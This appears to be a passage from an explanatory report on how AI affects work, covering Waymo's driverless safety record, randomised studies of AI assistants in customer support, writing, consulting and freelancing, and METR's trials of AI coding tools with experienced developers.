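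Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added other American cities. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Difference |
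|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police records for ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo leaves out freeways, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human count of injury crashes because people don't report about a third of them. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

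These are the company's own calculations, but outside researchers have reached a similar result on older data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) took the crash reports that companies had to file from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars had 4 per cent more than human drivers.

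Both comparisons measure the cars against the average motorist. Drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate, so the median driver on an ordinary day is probably safer than average, and a good professional taxi driver is probably safer still. A four-fifths reduction in injury crashes is large enough that the cars have very likely passed the median driver too. Neither set of figures can show whether they have passed the best taxi drivers.

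Rare situations came last partly because driving is mostly repetition. The recordings a system learns from are full of examples of keeping in lane and keeping a distance, but they include each kind of strange event only a few times or never, and there are a great many kinds. Yet a driver's safety depends on handling them. On the streets where Waymo works, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once in 4.8 million miles, or more than four centuries of driving at 10,000 miles a year. Engineers can't show that a car matches that record until it has driven many millions of miles.

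The second reason has more to do with the job than the technology. Driving is a bundle of tasks in Autor and Thompson's sense, so a taxi that needs help once a week still needs a driver all week. For years, carmakers have sold systems that steer and brake in ordinary traffic, but a person still has to stay alert and ready to take over, and IIHS warns that the monotony wears down attention. These systems automate the easy tail of driving tasks without replacing the driver.

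Once a car can handle the rare cases within an area, it no longer needs a driver there, so it can replace the best drivers as well as the worst. Waymo's cars still drive themselves only in limited areas and under certain conditions, and no company yet has a car that can drive anywhere a person can.

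## Customer-support agents

AI Navi supplied one part of a taxi driver's skill, whereas a large language model can draft nearly everything a support agent writes to a customer, so it affects the core of the job. Customer support is also unusually easy to study because firms record every chat and score every agent.

### An assistant trained on the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for an American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of them worked in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of which agents spent diagnosing the problem. A supplier built the company an assistant on GPT-3, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The assistant read the chat as it happened and showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. Customers never saw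 the assistant, and agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

The supplier trained the model on past conversations, each labelled with how long it took and whether the agent solved the problem, and gave extra weight to conversations by top performers. Good agents have habits they could not easily write down as rules, such as asking more questions before proposing a fix and recognising when a customer needs reassurance. A language model learns these patterns from examples, so the assistant could pass the best agents' habits to everyone else.

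The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training, and the budget capped the number of users, so members of the same team got access months apart. On the average team, 5 per cent of members had it in October and 70 per cent in January. This let the economists compare each agent's output before and after access with that of colleagues who were still waiting. The agents who got access were already better than the rest, so adjusting only for month and location overstates the gain in problems solved per hour, at 24 per cent. Allowing for each agent's own earlier record and experience reduces it to 15 per cent, or 0.30 more problems per hour on a base of 1.97. Agents finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, while the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

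Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ranked agents by speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. Problems solved per hour rose by around 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents overall and by 36 per cent for the bottom fifth. The top fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, solved a slightly smaller share of the problems they took on, and had slightly less satisfied customers. The bottom fifth gained 0.5 problems an hour, which implies a rise from about 1.4 to about 1.9, roughly the average agent's rate without help.

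Gains by experience followed the same pattern. With the assistant, agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while agents with more than a year in the job showed no gain. New agents took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 problems an hour without the assistant and two months with it. On many of the measures, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

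Some of this could be the return to form after bad luck that Marritt warns about. But the economists found that output rose in the lower, middle and upper thirds of agents after the assistant arrived, which a return to form would not produce. The company's randomised pilot with about 50 agents showed a similar gain, but it adds little because the economists had no records for its control group and had to compare the assisted agents with everyone else.

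### When the assistant went down

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which let the economists test whether agents had learned from it. Chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter than before the agent had access when the assistant was working, and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages. In outages a month after getting the assistant, agents were hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement during outages appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

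Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and the chats during outages may have been unusual. The records also cover only how long those chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem. Still, the effect builds up over months, which looks like learning. The agents' writing changed too, and low-skilled agents changed theirs more. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of low-skilled and high-skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among those with the assistant and stayed flat among those without it.

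Strong agents came to accept the assistant's suggestions as readily as weak agents did, but gained little from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that good agents stop writing better replies when an adequate one is already on the screen. If so, the company has a longer-term problem, because it keeps training the assistant on its best agents' chats.

### A randomised trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba studied 5,940 support agents on its shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. It gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant for four weeks from January 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The work was quicker and more standardised than at the software company. Most contacts were about refunds, chats lasted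 under eight minutes on average, and agents typically had two or three open at once.

On average the assistant helped only a little. Agents identified the problem 7.9 per cent faster, but whole chats were only 1.1 per cent shorter, and ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. After roughly 38 per cent of chats, customers came back about the same problem within three days, as often as before. Ni and colleagues explain that company rules, such as the refund policy, fix what an agent may offer, however well the reply is worded.

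The effect varied widely around the average. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. For each fifth, the table shows the effect of access to the assistant, relative to agents without access.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Share of dissatisfied customers | Time to identify the problem |
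|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | −21.5 points | −6.4% |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | −5.1 points | −10.4% |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.08 | −2.1 points | −10.9% |
| Fourth | 18.0% | no clear change | no clear change | −7.1% |
| Strongest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | +7.0 points | −3.9% |

Regression to the mean cannot explain these results, because the comparison is with similar agents chosen at random. Among agents with the assistant, the gap in ratings between the strongest and weakest fifths fell from 1.8 points to 0.9, mostly because the weakest improved but partly because the strongest got worse. Customers of the strongest fifth also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem, a rate that did not clearly change for any other fifth.

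So quality fell among the top agents, and by more than at the software company. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how good agents juggled their chats. An agent who gets through the opening of one chat quickly has time to start another, and the first customer then waits. They estimate that, for the strongest fifth of agents, going from using no suggestions to using one in every chat was associated with 27 per cent more time away from the chat (a result on the edge of statistical significance), 9 per cent slower replies, and a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of customers who returned within ten minutes.

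Ni and colleagues checked several other explanations. The strongest agents had much the same mix of problems as the weakest, the suggestions they received matched the final diagnosis about as often, and they had no more chats open than similar agents without the assistant. But the strongest agents' ratings fell by 1.5 points out of five, and the proposed explanation, disrupted work, slowed them by only 9 per cent, which seems too little to cause so large a drop. Ni and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with disrupted work but does not prove it.

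The "strongest" agents here were the best of a group with four months' experience on average, so the trial provides no evidence about veterans. But in the software company's data, quality also slipped a little among agents with more than a year in the job. In both places AI help narrowed the gap by improving the weaker agents' work, much as it did for Yokohama's taxi drivers, and it slightly harmed the work of those at the top. The five-worker example has no such loss because it assumes that each worker uses the better of the AI's work and their own, which real agents don't always do.

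### When AI answers alone

Taobao's customers talk to a chatbot before they reach a person. The chatbot looks up the order and offers solutions from a fixed list, so the agents in the trial handled only the problems it had failed to solve. Other companies have since used language models as the first point of contact, and a few have published figures. Those companies chose their own measures, and no outside researcher has checked the figures the way economists checked the assistants.

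Airbnb, the holiday-rental company, introduced an AI assistant for American customers in April 2025. That August, Fortune (2025) reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, claimed the assistant had reduced the need for human intervention by 15 per cent. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Airbnb (2026) stated that the assistant resolved, without a human agent, over 40 per cent of the issues guests brought to it, up from roughly a third in the previous quarter. The trade site CX Dive reported that the share was nearly 45 per cent by the second quarter.

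The 15 per cent figure measures something different from the later ones, so the rise from 15 to 45 per cent overstates the improvement. The later figures also cover only people who began with the assistant, and Airbnb's statement does not explain how the company counts a guest who gives up. At Taobao, more than a third of customers came back within three days even after talking to a person, so a case counted as "resolved" may not be settled. Even so, the share rose by about ten points in half a year, measured in roughly the same way.

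Airbnb does not publish a breakdown of the contacts that still reach its staff. Its AI assistant can cancel a booking or change the dates within the chat, the trade site ShortTermRentalz reported in 2025. Airbnb's CEO, Brian Chesky, told analysts that support was the hardest problem in AI, according to CX Dive. The stakes are high, and the assistant has to judge difficult cases and know when to pass the customer to a person. This suggests that AI takes requests that a clear policy settles, while people take many of the disputes.

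Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further with automation and then partly reversed it. Its chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, handled about two thirds of customer chats in its first month in early 2024, according to Sacra's investment-research note *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna later estimated that the chatbot did the work of more than 850 full-time agents. By May 2025 customers were complaining about quality, and the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was bringing back human agents, according to Tearsheet's *3 things Klarna*.

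Klarna's reversal was limited. According to Value The Markets' *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, AI still handled about two thirds of enquiries, the same share as at the start, and human contractors on gig-style terms handled the rest. In *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, a Polish article on the episode, Chum (2026) concludes that complicated cases need experts. Sacra adds that Klarna also keeps people for its premium members. Because Klarna left the common enquiries with AI, its mistake seems to have been overestimating how well it could serve the remaining third without enough people.

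At both companies, AI working alone appears to have taken the simple tail of tasks first, as dial switching did with local calls. AI assistance gave its largest gains on less common problems. At the software company studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, half of all chats were about either payroll and tax or account access. The assistant shortened those chats by about 10 per cent, chats about less common problems by 14 per cent, and chats about the rarest by 11 per cent. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so a suggestion saves little time there. On uncommon problems the agent lacks experience, but the model still has enough examples to help. When it had too few, it offered no suggestions. The smaller gains from assistance on common problems therefore don't mean that AI is least able to handle those problems alone.

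### Fewer agents, or cheaper ones

Neither field study could measure hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 per cent fewer working hours, though faster and better support might lead more customers to seek help. The most direct evidence on employment so far comes from payroll records of young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

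Contact centres can cut staff quickly without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Industry estimates that the economists cite put turnover at 60 per cent a year. The people who lose out are those the firm would have hired, as happened to young women when telephone exchanges switched to dial. But AI help can also make existing agents more likely to stay. At the software company, agents with less than six months' service were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave when they had the assistant, from a base of 25 per cent, though the company may have given it first to people it expected to stay.

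Klarna is shrinking across the whole company in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expects its workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without lay-offs, because about 20 per cent of employees leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would drop below 2,000 in two years if it hired nobody, so the plan leaves room for substantial hiring. Klarna also told investors that average pay had risen 60 per cent since 2022, as Mukherjee reported for Reuters, and that it had spent part of its savings from AI on higher wages. As with the accounting clerks, some of that increase may only reflect lower-paid staff leaving.

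## Writers, consultants and translators

Support agents answer one company's customers, and a suggested reply usually either solves the problem or doesn't. Marketers, grant writers and consultants also write for a living, but their work is more open-ended and its quality is partly a matter of opinion. Economists began testing ChatGPT on such work within weeks of its release. The early experiments again found that the weakest workers gained most, but other experiments found that the gap between weaker and stronger workers did not narrow, or that it widened.

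### Half an hour of writing

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals in January and February 2023 to do two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes. Between the two, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent similar effort on signing up. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

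People with access to ChatGPT finished 11 minutes sooner than the others, who took 27 minutes on average, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. Those with a low grade on the first task gained one to two points on the second and saved about ten minutes, while those with a high grade kept their grade and saved as much time. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so a person's unaided grade was almost no help in predicting their grade with ChatGPT.

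The reason is that ChatGPT did nearly all the writing. A third of the group with access reported handing in its first answer unedited. Another 53 per cent reported editing, but they were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and those who edited for longer did not get better grades. The graders also marked unedited ChatGPT answers, and ChatGPT users scored no higher than these. GPT-3.5's unedited answers were therefore probably better than around two thirds of the unaided submissions. This is close to the five-worker example in which AI has passed the median worker and the weaker ones hand in its work.

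The tasks suited ChatGPT because they called for fairly generic writing from a short brief, with no need to check facts or know a particular firm. Two weeks later, 34 per cent of those who had been offered ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, against 18 per cent of the others. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no help in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or their company's products.

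### Consultants and a misleading case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's reach, consultants who had it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 43 per cent, and those in the upper half by 17 per cent.

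Those last two figures overstate the narrowing. They compare people with their own scores on the initial test, so some of the difference is the regression to the mean that Marritt warns about. The same gain in points is also a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one. But the gains differ so much that there was probably still some narrowing.

The researchers also wrote a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, although it looked no harder than the rest. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the figures misled anyone who did not read the notes closely. Consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. They did this kind of work every day but had not noticed that the case was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

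*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). Research on AI at work is often published long after newer models have replaced the one it tested.

### Closing a gap in education

Professionals in one firm have similar schooling, since the firm hired them partly for it. To compare people with different schooling in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies in late 2025. They classed 520 as less educated, meaning they had finished high school but completed less than half of any later course. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a café, a food delivery service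 or an appliance shop. Participants had to find the cause in a report containing text, a chart and a table, then write back with a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use a chat window with GPT-4.1, which already had the report.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, so the gap shrank by three quarters to 0.139, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. Only 13 per cent of the less educated and 21 per cent of the more educated reached the top of the scale with AI, so the limit on scores does not explain the narrowing.

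GPT-5-mini marked the answers and might favour text written by another OpenAI model. Two economics students who did not know who had used AI also marked a tenth of the answers, and their marks corresponded closely to the model's. The other weakness is that a third of participants did not finish, though people with and without AI dropped out at similar rates.

Immediately afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the same problem, as if the boss had asked in person, and answer two multiple-choice questions about it. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and the more educated gained a statistically uncertain 0.071. The gap between the education groups was 0.200 among people who had worked with AI and 0.300 among people who had not, so about two thirds of it remained, compared with only a quarter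 in the written replies.

How much people learned varied with how they had worked. Cruces and colleagues took the participants who had asked the assistant for help with most parts of the task and split them by how long they had spent on it. The quick and slow groups did equally well on the task. On the questions without AI, the slow group scored 0.732 standard deviations above people who had used little help and spent little time, while the quick group scored only 0.065 above them. Participants chose how long to spend, so the slow group may simply have been more conscientious already.

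The chat logs help explain the small remaining gap. Both education groups sent about three messages, and about two thirds of each asked for a full draft. The more educated group gave somewhat more detailed instructions and more often organised the conversation in steps. The less educated group was 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text into their answer unchanged.

### Experiments without compression

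In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, graduates and non-graduates gained about equally from ChatGPT. One reason is that the gap between them was smaller to begin with. Without ChatGPT, graduates did somewhat better on all three tasks, but the difference was statistically clear only on the hardest one, the dense passage. Cruces and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately wrote a task that less educated people would find hard.

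With ChatGPT, the spread of grades as a share of the average grade fell slightly on the email, from 38 to 36 per cent, and on the passage, from 50 to 46 per cent. It rose from 36 to 42 per cent on the essays about universal basic income, where participants had to judge which was more persuasive. That question had no right answer, and Haslberger and colleagues thought it was also harder to explain to ChatGPT.

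Without ChatGPT, participants aged 35 or under scored about the same as those over 50, or slightly better. With it, they scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale. All participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so the older ones were probably keener on technology than most people their age, and the gap may be wider in the general population.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group an adviser built on GPT-4 and measured the businesses' revenue and profits. According to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser had no detectable effect on average. But it made owners who had been doing badly do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those who had been doing well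 may have done over 15 per cent better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to act on.

Skill at using AI was the deciding factor in a study of 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked the students to learn how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent in the exam afterwards, and the other group averaged 48.

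Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low ones, and those who already knew the subject gained no more than those who didn't. Anand and Idan also rated each student's skill at writing clear prompts, checking the answers and refining them, which they call AI interaction competence. Students who scored high gained more. Beginners with this skill gained the most, while those without it gained far less.

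Beginners did somewhat better with a concept map that outlined the essential topics and the order in which to study them. Their average score rose from 38 to 45 per cent and their scores were less spread out, mainly because the map helped students who were poor at using ChatGPT. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

This evidence is weaker than that from the larger experiments. With 179 students, Anand and Idan could easily have missed a moderate effect of grades or prior knowledge, and the benefit of the concept map was only borderline statistically significant. They also describe the measure of skill inconsistently, as a self-assessment in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. And since the students were learning about language models, those who were good with ChatGPT may already have known more about the subject.

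### Why the results differ

| Study | AI | What people produced | Could they hand in the AI's answer? | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | GPT-3.5 | A short piece of business writing | Yes | Weaker writers |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Consulting tasks within AI's reach | Yes | Lower-scoring consultants |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Solution to a misleading case | Yes, but it was often wrong | Nobody; AI users did worse |
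| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | A diagnosis and solution by email | Yes | Less educated people |
| Haslberger and colleagues | ChatGPT, mid-2023 | Three short written answers | Yes | Younger people; no difference by education |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | Revenue and profit | No | Probably owners already doing well |
| Anand and Idan | Free ChatGPT | Exam answers, without AI | No | People skilled at using AI |

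Task length explains little. The British tasks were among the shortest, and ChatGPT did not narrow the gap between education groups there. The AI's capability cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4 narrowed the gap among consultants but apparently widened it among Kenyan business owners.

The need to judge the AI's advice fits the results better. The gap narrowed where the AI's text was good and people could hand it in as finished work. Support agents could also send many of the suggested replies unchanged. Kenyan shopkeepers had to choose a suggestion and carry it out before they earned anything from it, and some suggestions were evidently bad for some businesses. In the misleading case, the consultants had to reject an answer that looked complete. The British essays fall in between, and the spread of their grades grew.

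But tasks that require judgement do not always favour strong performers. In a comment on Lichtinger's article, a researcher argued that AI is most likely to raise weaker performers towards the level of stronger ones on well-defined problems, where its answers are more often right and easier to check. In the researcher's own experiment, the gap narrowed partly because strong performers got worse. The suggested reason was that they already had ideas, and the AI gave them more material than they could sort through.

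The AI's ability still matters because it determines how much the user has to judge. An owner could follow any suggestion from an adviser who was always right. If that is the mechanism, a stronger model should do less harm to the weakest Kenyan businesses, and repeating the experiment with one would test this. GPT-4.1, the newest assistant in the table, was older than the model that Cruces and colleagues used for marking.

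### A separate skill

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a study from November 2026, found only a loose connection between how well people solve problems alone and how well they do with AI. The correlation was 0.34, which means the two abilities have under 12 per cent of their variation in common. This suggests that skill at using AI is not simply general ability, and that the people who are best without AI are not necessarily the best with it. The estimate is uncertain, since in a smaller subsample the share of variation that ability alone could not explain may have been as low as 38 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the main result.

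AI helped people who were weakest alone the most and reduced the spread between users by 59 per cent. People who were better at theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend, did better with AI but no better alone. Perhaps people who are good with AI explain a problem better because they have a clearer idea of what information the model still needs. The pattern did not fit the idea that they mainly correct the model's mistakes.

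AI can narrow the performance gaps within a profession and also change how its workers rank. The median worker with AI may not have been the median worker before, and some of the top performers may be new to the top. Employers who rank staff by their old results may therefore misjudge them. These changes in rank also make it harder to say whether the best workers gain, because the answer depends on whether researchers ranked people before or after they had AI. Most studies rank them before.

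### Freelancers whose clients have ChatGPT

In the experiments, researchers paid people for text that ChatGPT had largely written. Clients have no reason to pay for that text if they can get it themselves. Freelance platforms are a good place to look for a resulting drop in hiring, because clients there hire by the job and can stop at any time.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' jobs per month fell by 2 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent relative to the others. Their chance of starting any new job each month fell by 1.2 percentage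 points, about a tenth of the usual rate. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the 2022 release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. These losses are modest, but the data end only five months after ChatGPT appeared.

Earlier research suggested that strong workers are generally less threatened by market shocks, while the experiments with AI suggested that weaker workers gain more from it. Hui and colleagues tested which pattern held on Upwork using six signs of quality: number of past jobs, past earnings, the experience level past clients had asked for, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, job success rate, and hourly rate. None of them protected freelancers, and on several measures the stronger ones seemed to lose more. Many of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference, and Hui and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive". Their summary for Brookings,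 *Is generative AI a job killer?*, is less cautious and describes the losses as especially pronounced among experienced freelancers.

There are two reasons to doubt that the top lost more than the bottom. First, the data leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023. If weaker freelancers were quicker to give up, the losses at the bottom were larger than they look. Second, Hui and colleagues had data on badges, success rates and hourly rates only from the end of the period, when ChatGPT might already have changed them. But the other three measures date from before the release, and high scores on them did not protect freelancers either.

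Hui and colleagues suggest several explanations but could not test them. Top freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices much after ChatGPT arrived. Weaker freelancers may have been more likely to use ChatGPT. Or top freelancers may have been doing jobs that were easier to replace. The first two explanations fit well with Noy and Zhang's experiment. If a mediocre writer with ChatGPT produces work as good as a top-rated writer's, clients have less reason to pay extra for a top rating.

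*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a 2025 study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. The paper also reports that in work that AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Short jobs are usually cheap, so demand fell fastest for cheap jobs, even though cheap freelancers did not clearly do worst.

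Those findings are compatible because they are based on rankings of different things. Reputation measures how well someone does a kind of job, not how hard that job is to replace. A freelancer may have earned a perfect record on hundreds of short product descriptions, for example, and that record helps little once clients start to generate the descriptions themselves.

The papers from 2025 and 2026 provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because some rely on the same study. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) repeats the result of Hui and colleagues but cautions that the losses of high-quality workers were not always statistically significant. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) also relies on that study for its statement that top-rated freelancers fared no better. The 2025 review also notes that platforms are a small part of the labour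 market, with short individual contracts and hardly any teams, so a salaried copywriter with colleagues and regular clients could have a very different experience.

### Translators

Translators have faced capable machines for longer than other writers. According to Hui and colleagues, a 2023 study by Yilmaz and colleagues found that Google's machine translation had reduced translators' employment on a platform by about 4.8 per cent, and by more for tasks with analytical elements. This is surprising, since one would expect analytical work to be the hardest for a machine. Qiao and colleagues found that translators lost work again after ChatGPT's release, and that experienced translators were apparently more likely to leave.

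Outside the platforms, translators at the lower-paid end of the trade seem to be worse off. Agencies increasingly ask them to correct machine drafts, known as post-editing, and pay them less for it than for translating. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes agencies imposing this work on translators. It also describes reports that people are leaving the industry, especially subtitling, where some now complain of a talent shortage. At the premium end, it cites one translator who insists that clients still need high-quality work. On this account, the profession has become somewhat polarised.

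This account rests largely on anecdotes, and a translator who works for premium clients has an interest in saying that premium work is safe. It may also differ from the platform studies because the two count different people as top translators. The best-rated people on a platform compete for short jobs from strangers. A specialist who translates contracts or annual reports for regular clients may never appear there, so the platform data can't show how such people have fared.

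A translator who checks machine drafts all day also gets less practice at translating. *From Producing to Validating* argues that freelancers face "compounding" deskilling. The market values their existing skills less, so they learn whatever will bring in work this month and fall further behind in the deeper skills that might have protected them. If the argument is right, fewer freelancers will reach the premium end of the market. The paper proposes a mechanism, though, and nobody can yet measure its effect over a career.

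Prices are the least well documented part of the market. Hui and colleagues could not see what clients offered for each job, so they estimated prices by dividing a freelancer's monthly income by the number of jobs. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market, but they generally thought it would replace other people. Several years of experiments had found that AI lets workers finish sooner. The interviews suggest that clients may get the benefit, because once they use the same tools and know how long a job takes, the price is based on the shorter time.

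## Programmers

Studies of writers mostly tested chatbots, but programmers have worked with three kinds of tool. GitHub's Copilot, which came out in June 2022, suggested the rest of the line or block of code that a programmer was typing. Later, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code could take an instruction in plain English, edit files, run the program and correct their own errors while the programmer followed along. The newest agents finish tasks unsupervised. The evidence on who gains most has changed with the tools, so the date of a study matters a good deal.

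### Autocomplete at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pools three randomised experiments with Copilot, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between September 2022 and December 2023, each company gave some of its developers access before the rest. The economists counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review before the code joins the main program. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more pull requests a week. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.

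Only Microsoft supplied data on rank and length of service. The economists split its developers into a lower and an upper group in three ways, and the table shows how much Copilot raised each group's weekly pull requests.

| Developers ranked by | Lower group | Upper group |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the company | +40% | +7% |
| Length of service | +39% | +13% |
| Pull requests before the trial | +33% | +24% |

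Juniors seem to have gained more, as in customer support, though none of the three differences is statistically clear. The ranking by earlier output comes closest to a ranking by skill, and it shows the smallest gap. So the difference may come more from the kind of work juniors do than from their lower skill. Senior staff at Microsoft spend less of their time writing code. Long-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, which lowers their average gain.

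### Slower, then faster

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested a much more expert group in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on the mature open-source projects in the trial. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 tasks on those projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

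Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

These developers were in the top tail for this code, because few people knew it better. An assistant had to outperform someone who already knew where everything was. The trial had no novices, so it can't show whether AI would have narrowed the gap between weak and strong developers. Its most durable result may be that the developers' own estimates were wrong, since much of what people believe about AI and programming comes from asking programmers.

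In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect, but METR thinks both probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay (which METR had cut from $150 to $50 an hour). Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, in case they were assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

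The best available trial moved from a clear slowdown to a probable gain within a year, but the developers most enthusiastic about agents are missing from it. The current size of the gain is very uncertain. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed and a rise of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they remembered the first trial. METR (2026) also used a language model to compare 5,305 agent sessions by seven of its staff with the time an unaided engineer would need, and the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher regards these estimates as a soft upper limit on the real improvement.

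### Who delegates well to an agent

Autocomplete users judge one line at a time, while agent users have to describe a whole task and then review a long set of changes. Working with an agent is therefore closer to what senior engineers already do with junior engineers.

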